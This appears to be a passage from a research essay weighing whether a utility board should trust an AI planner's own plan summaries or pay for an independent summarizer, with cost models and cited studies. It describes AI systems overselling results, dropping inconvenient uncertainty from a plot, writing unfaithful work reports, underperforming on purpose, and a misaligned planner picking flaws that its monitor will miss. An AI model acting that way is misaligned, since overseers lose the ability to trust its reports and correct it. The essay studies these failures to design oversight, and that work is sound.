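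Wei Dai's earlier essay *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (November 2025) gives part of the reasoning behind this. A safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. They are unlikely to allow an AI to be deployed until its legible problems are solved, but they may allow it despite illegible ones. Solving legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. In the utility's case, fixing an obvious habit of overselling could lead the board to trust its planner with harder plans before anyone has found out what the planner can't detect.

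This argument depends on distortion being easy to notice, and often it isn't. One commenter on the Redwood Research essay quoted Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard who used Claude to write a paper. Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match. After days of corrections, Schwartz asked it to check for mistakes and it found no more. It then drew a plot with a convincing uncertainty band, but it had dropped one source of uncertainty for being too large and smoothed the curve to look better. Schwartz realised that he would have to check every step himself, which few review boards could do. Asking the model for errors usually worked for Greenblatt, but it didn't reveal these.

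An employee of an AI company described the overselling as easier to detect than scheming, but admitted underestimating how common and important it was before reading Greenblatt's account. If someone at an AI company can miss this, a utility can too. Both reports are anecdotes, but together they suggest that people can easily notice distortion only when the work is easy to check.

Leaders also might not hold back an AI with a known problem. Greenblatt thinks companies would probably keep using an AI internally even with strong evidence that it was scheming. If he is right, noticing distortion is not enough to protect against it. A commenter on Wei Dai's earlier essay argued that progress on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse, giving RLHF as the main example. Training an AI until reviewers stop noticing its overselling could leave in place the overselling they can't notice. That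 outcome would be as dangerous as Wei Dai fears, but the cause would still be distortion.

Greenblatt has better evidence about present systems, because retraining and direct questions have both shown models doing worse than they could. Wei Dai's argument is stronger as a warning about what could still go wrong after dishonesty is fixed. Innocent errors involve no hidden motive or knowledge, so an organisation that tests only for honesty would have no reason to suspect them.

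### When planners outgrow their reviewers

A more capable planner may shift the balance between distortion and incapacity in either direction. Suppose a planner can explain 25 of 100 dangers but holds back 60% of those. Distortion then causes 15 failures and incapacity causes 75. A better planner working on the same plans finds more of the dangers and can explain 60. If it still holds back 60% of those, distortion causes 36 failures and incapacity causes 40. The board learns about 24 dangers instead of 10, but distortion now causes nearly half the failures.

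However, a utility with a better planner will probably give it harder plans. If the planner can explain only 20 of the dangers in those plans, distortion falls to 12 and incapacity rises to 80. Greenblatt's experience suggests that people keep pushing AIs towards the limit of what they can do, and he expects misalignment to remain most common there. A test that uses the same plans every year would therefore show steady improvement while the board's situation got worse.

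Greater capability alone is unlikely to reduce the share that a planner holds back. The models that Ren and colleagues tested didn't become more honest with more computing power, and the researchers attribute the better honesty scores to developers' design choices and fine-tuning. Hägele and colleagues forecast unpredictable failures, but they make an exception for AIs that developers train towards the wrong objective. They worry that consistent pursuit of that objective will come to dominate such an AI's errors as greater capability removes the others. Rewarding a planner for approval would be an example of such training.

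If developers succeeded at alignment, incapacity would be the main remaining failure almost by definition, since the planner would have no stake that could distort the summary. How much of that failure remained would depend on whether the board knew the planner was aligned. A summary only has to lead the board to the right decision, not convey every reason. A planner that can't explain what its 300 switching actions do to the grid could still write, "You would reject this plan if you understood it," and a board with good grounds to trust the planner could act on that sentence. Dangers the planner hadn't found would remain, as would any mistakes about what the board values.

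An aligned planner could also choose a plan that is easier to explain, or state which parts it couldn't check. A planner that only looked aligned could write the same summary, so the board has to base its trust on evidence from outside the summary.

That evidence is hard to gather because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to rely instead on honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal. In most fields later work corrects such judgements, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if none of the AIs helping with the research were scheming. The board would then be relying on somebody else's summary of the evidence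 that its planner is honest, and that summary can also fail through distortion or incapacity.

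## When a separate summarizer is worth its costs

A utility that can't be sure its planner is honest can still estimate whether a separate summarizer is worth paying for. It has to weigh the flaws in the plan that the planner's own summary would leave out against the cost of running the summarizer and the loss of information available only to the planner.

### Computation and delay

Reading the plan is cheap. If each of the 10,000 switching actions takes 100 tokens, the plan is a million tokens. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the price of Anthropic's Opus models as $5 per million input tokens, so one reading would cost about $5 and a hundred readings about $500. The utility would spend more than that on simulations and on engineers to follow up the summarizer's reports.

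On small jobs, review can use more tokens than the work itself. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had one model solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems while another accepted or rejected each answer. After a rejection, the solver could revise once. Without review, the solver used 668 tokens per problem and got 52 right. A reviewer from another model family raised the number of correct answers to 64 but increased total token use fivefold. A much weaker reviewer doubled token use without changing any answers. Tanveer cautions that the weak model behaved differently under a longer prompt, but the result is still a reason to avoid the cheapest summarizer available.

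The harm from delay depends on how urgent the plan is. If the maintenance plan saves $3 million a year, each day of waiting costs about $8,200, which is modest for a yearly plan. But a plan to restore power after a storm may be useless an hour later.

Following up a warning also takes time. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations in which a developer challenged a claim in an AI agent's report and the agent conceded that it was false or unsupported. Resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more turns from the developer and 12.7 minutes of the agent's working time, plus the time the developer spent reading and thinking. A board that meets once a month would take far longer to complete the same exchange.

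### What only the planner knows

Much of what a planner knows is in its records, and the utility can give those to a separate summarizer so that it doesn't have to depend on the planner's own report. The report is a poor substitute for the records. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with the logs of what they did in more than 5,000 real sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven, and an AI model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble that plan instead of the work.

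The planner may also have information that it never wrote down, such as its confidence in its estimate of a repair time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes a "privileged access hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a model can draw on information about itself that nobody could reliably recover by watching its behaviour. If this is true of planners, an outside summarizer will miss some of what an honest planner would have reported.

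The strongest support comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, such as "Hint: A", and recorded how its answer changed when they removed the hint. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B and a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict these results. The copy got 83.4% of the predictions exactly right and Llama got 58.1%. In another task, they replaced part of Qwen's internal activity with activity from a different input and had the copy and Llama predict its answer. The copy was right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%.

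In a third task, a copy of the model being described did better than a much larger separate model. The task was to describe what kind of text activates a given feature inside Llama-3.1-8B. A trained copy of that model scored 76 out of 100, while Llama-3.1-70B, almost nine times as large, scored at most 74. The gap was much wider, 50 against 34 on a different scale, when the models described whole patterns of activity, which hadn't appeared in training.

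Without training, however, Qwen correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint only 8.9% of the time. An off-the-shelf planner may therefore have inside knowledge that it can't express. The successful explainers were retrained copies of the models they explained, which suggests a compromise. A utility that controlled the training could retrain a copy of its planner to explain plans, without rewarding it for winning approval. The copy might keep much of the planner's inside knowledge, but also its habits and blind spots.

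Such a copy would need updating if the planner continued to learn. In an experiment on Qwen3-8B, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) varied the share of training explanations that matched the model's current behaviour. The model's own explanations kept up with changes in its behaviour when at least 70% of the training explanations matched, but became unreliable at 60% or below.

Models also have a small advantage when they explain themselves without special training. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had models make judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a similar patient, with and without its explanation. Let A₁ be their accuracy with the explanation and A₀ their accuracy without it. The share of errors that the explanation removes is

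(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Across 18 models this share ranged from 11% to 37%. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each model's own explanation with one from a model in a different family that had reached the same judgement. The share fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so these substitutes provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Between 5% and 15% of the models' own explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians.

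Other experiments have found that models have no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested what caused it by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of such edits, both on themselves and on each other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model without this training, did about as well or better from the transcript alone.

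Li and colleagues had found an advantage with the same pair of models, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or models may need more training data when the behaviour is this varied, because they have to learn how the target generally behaves before inside knowledge can help.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models could predict how often they would do things like give in to pushback or lie under pressure. When models saw records of their past behaviour, the average correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was 0.19. An outside model that saw the same records reached 0.28. Models also predicted less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models were similarly lenient when rating their own earlier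 outputs, which they scored more favourably than identical outputs they believed came from another model.

The kind of task may matter too. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity or a different model's. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, classifiers using the model's own activity did about 5% better for factual recall but no better for mathematics. Scheduling outages probably has more in common with mathematics than with recalling facts.

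An outsider also lacks the history of the work, though this may be a small loss. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. It found 28% of the errors when given the full history of how each piece was produced, and 27% in a fresh session with only the finished piece. It made fewer complaints that didn't match a planted error in the fresh session, but the fresh session's overall advantage was too small to rule out chance.

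Together, the experiments suggest that self-knowledge gives a model an advantage in some tasks, but usually a small one. They also concern how models explain their own behaviour, whereas the board mostly needs to know how a plan will affect the city. A separate summarizer can look for those effects in the plan and the network map. It is at a greater disadvantage when explaining which of the planner's assumptions are shaky.

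### The break-even calculation

Suppose a plan has a serious flaw with probability q, and approving a flawed plan costs L. Nobody could convey a share h of these flaws to the board. The planner's summary misses a share m of the rest, and an independent summary misses a share s. (The letters have new meanings here.) The expected loss from flaws that get through is

- qL[h + (1 − h)m] with the planner's summary
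- qL[h + (1 − h)s] with the independent summary

Replacing the planner's summary therefore pays if the difference is greater than its running cost, c:

qL(1 − h)(m − s) > c

The numbers in this example are invented, and one unit is $10,000. A flawed plan costs 1,000 units, or $10 million (L = 1,000), and one plan in 20 has a serious flaw (q = 0.05). The independent summary misses a tenth of the flaws that somebody could explain (s = 0.1). The table shows the gain from switching to an independent summary, before subtracting its cost.

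| Planner | Most flaws explainable (h = 0.2) | Few flaws explainable (h = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (m = 0.02) | −3.2 | −0.4 |
| Shades its summaries (m = 0.3) | 8 | 1 |
| Badly misaligned (m = 0.6) | 20 | 2.5 |

A running cost of $20,000 (c = 2) would cover one day's delay and about $12,000 of computing and engineers' time. At that cost, replacing the summary of a planner that slants its summaries saves the utility money when most flaws are explainable, but not when few are. If the planner is honest, replacing its summary loses money even if the independent summary is free.

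The utility doesn't know which planner it has. Let r be the chance that the planner is badly misaligned, and suppose that if it isn't, it is honest. At h = 0.2, the average gain is 20r − 3.2(1 − r), which exceeds 2 once r passes about 22%. At h = 0.9, the average gain is 2.5r − 0.4(1 − r), which exceeds 2 only once r passes about 83%.

On these numbers, when a plan is harder to understand, a board must suspect the planner much more strongly to justify an independent summary. Higher stakes can offset this. The explainable share of flaws is one-eighth as large at h = 0.9 as at h = 0.2, so the gain is the same if a mistake does eight times as much harm.

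The result also depends heavily on how well the utility instructs the summarizer. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports by coding agents. They then gave GPT-6 Astra each report and the record of the work behind it. It caught 60% of such claims when they only asked it to look for them, and 87% when they gave it a guide to the usual kinds of misstatement and had it check the report claim by claim.

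If a summarizer missed flaws in a plan at those rates, s would be 0.4 without the guide and 0.13 with it. For a planner with m = 0.3, and with h = 0.2, a summarizer without the guide would leave the utility 4 units worse off, and one with the guide would leave it nearly 7 units better off. These rates are only rough estimates for a summarizer, because Astra was checking claims on a page, and a summarizer also has to notice what nobody has mentioned.

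### Where the calculation may be too generous

The calculation assumes that the independent summary misses the same share of flaws whoever wrote the plan. But a misaligned planner may choose flaws because the summarizer is likely to miss them. Suppose s rises to 0.4 when the planner is misaligned and stays at 0.1 when it is honest. At h = 0.2, separation is worthwhile only if the chance of misalignment is above about 46%. At h = 0.9, it is never worthwhile, because the gain is 1 and the loss is 2 even when the planner is certain to be misaligned.

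The formula also leaves out sound plans that the board rejects because of a false warning. Let B be the value of a sound plan, and f the extra share of sound plans that the board rejects because of the independent summary. The added cost is (1 − q)fB. If a sound plan is worth the $3 million it saves, or 300 units, wrongly rejecting 2% of sound plans costs 0.95 × 0.02 × 300 = 5.7 units. The running cost had already reduced the gain from 8 units to 6, so this uses up almost all of what was left.

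The rate of false warnings can vary widely between reviewers. In Tanveer's trial, the reviewer from another family rejected only 2% of correct answers but caught just 56% of the wrong ones. When the solver reviewed its own answers, it caught 85% of the wrong ones but also rejected 35% of the correct ones. At a 35% rate, false warnings about plans would cost the utility about 100 units. The utility could reduce this cost by sending doubtful plans back for checking instead of rejecting them. If a false warning delays a plan by a month and loses a twelfth of the savings, the cost falls to about 8 units at a 35% rate and about 0.5 at a 2% rate.

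Even a 2% false-warning rate is a problem when flaws are hard to explain. As h rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the share of flawed plans that the independent summary identifies falls from 72% to 9%, and the share of its warnings that are false rises from about a third to about four fifths. A board that kept investigating false warnings might start to ignore all warnings.

A summary without warnings can also do harm. If the independent summary of a plan contains no warnings, the chance that the plan has a serious flaw falls from 5% to about 1.5% at h = 0.2, but only to about 4.6% at h = 0.9. The board might be equally reassured in both cases. Suppose it cancels engineers' spot checks because an independent reader found nothing, and those checks would have caught a tenth of the remaining flaws. At h = 0.9, cancelling the checks loses about 4.6 units, compared with a gain of only 1 unit from the independent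 summary.

### Other ways to spend the effort

The utility could spend the same money and time in other ways. The next table shows how much several options gain over relying on the summary from a planner that shades its accounts (m = 0.3). The gains again exclude each option's costs.

| Option | h = 0.2 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the planner's summary with an independent one | 8 | 1 |
| Read both summaries | 10.8 | 1.35 |
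| Approve in stages, averting a fifth of the remaining loss | 4.4 | 9.3 |
| Demand simpler plans (h = 0.5) and use an independent summary | – | 19 |

**Reading both summaries** preserves the information that only the planner has. If the two writers miss flaws independently, the probability that both miss an explainable flaw is m × s, which here is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. With an honest planner and h = 0.2, adding the independent summary gains 0.72 units, whereas replacing the planner's summary loses 3.2. The chance of misalignment at which the independent summary breaks even falls from 22% to about 6% at h = 0.2, and from 83% to about 73% at h = 0.9. The benefit shrinks if the writers tend to miss the same flaws, and the board must handle false warnings from both.

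Two summaries may also disagree. Suppose the planner puts the risk of a city-wide blackout at 1% and the separate summarizer puts it at 3%, and neither can justify its figure. The board has learned that at least one of them doesn't understand the plan well enough, but it still doesn't know the risk, and a third summary might only add another figure. The disagreement is useful if it leads the board to ask for a simpler plan or approve a shorter stretch of work.

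Simpler plans reduce h, the share of flaws that nobody can explain. With independent summaries, cutting h from 0.9 to 0.5 gains 50 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 18 units. Replacing the planner's account with an independent summary gains only 1 unit when h is 0.9, but 5 when h is 0.5, so simpler plans also make the independent summary more useful.

But 18 units is only 6% of the plan's savings, so simplifying the plan is worthwhile only if it loses less than that. Losing a quarter of the savings, about the proportion of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues' arithmetic model lost in exchange for readability, would mean losing 75 units. The utility might do better to simplify only the dangerous parts. A rule against overlapping outages on lines that feed a hospital would be easy to check and might reduce the savings very little.

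**Approval in stages** can limit the damage from a flaw even if nobody could describe it. If the board approves one month at a time and stops when something goes wrong, it may avert part of the loss. Staging is more valuable for hard plans, where more flaws get through. It works badly for the hospital, whose plan would look safe until March. A planner that must let the board stop the plan each month may also find fewer savings than one that can commit to a full year.

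**Refusing the plan** makes sense when the chance of a serious flaw is above B/(B + L). With savings (B) of 300 units and a possible loss (L) of 1,000, that is about 23%. Refusing every plan would give up 285 units of expected savings to avoid an expected loss of at most 50. If a flaw could cost $100 million instead of $10 million, the threshold would fall to about 3%. The board should then approve a plan with a clean independent summary if h = 0.2, because the remaining risk is 1.5%, but refuse it if h = 0.9, because the remaining risk is 4.6%.
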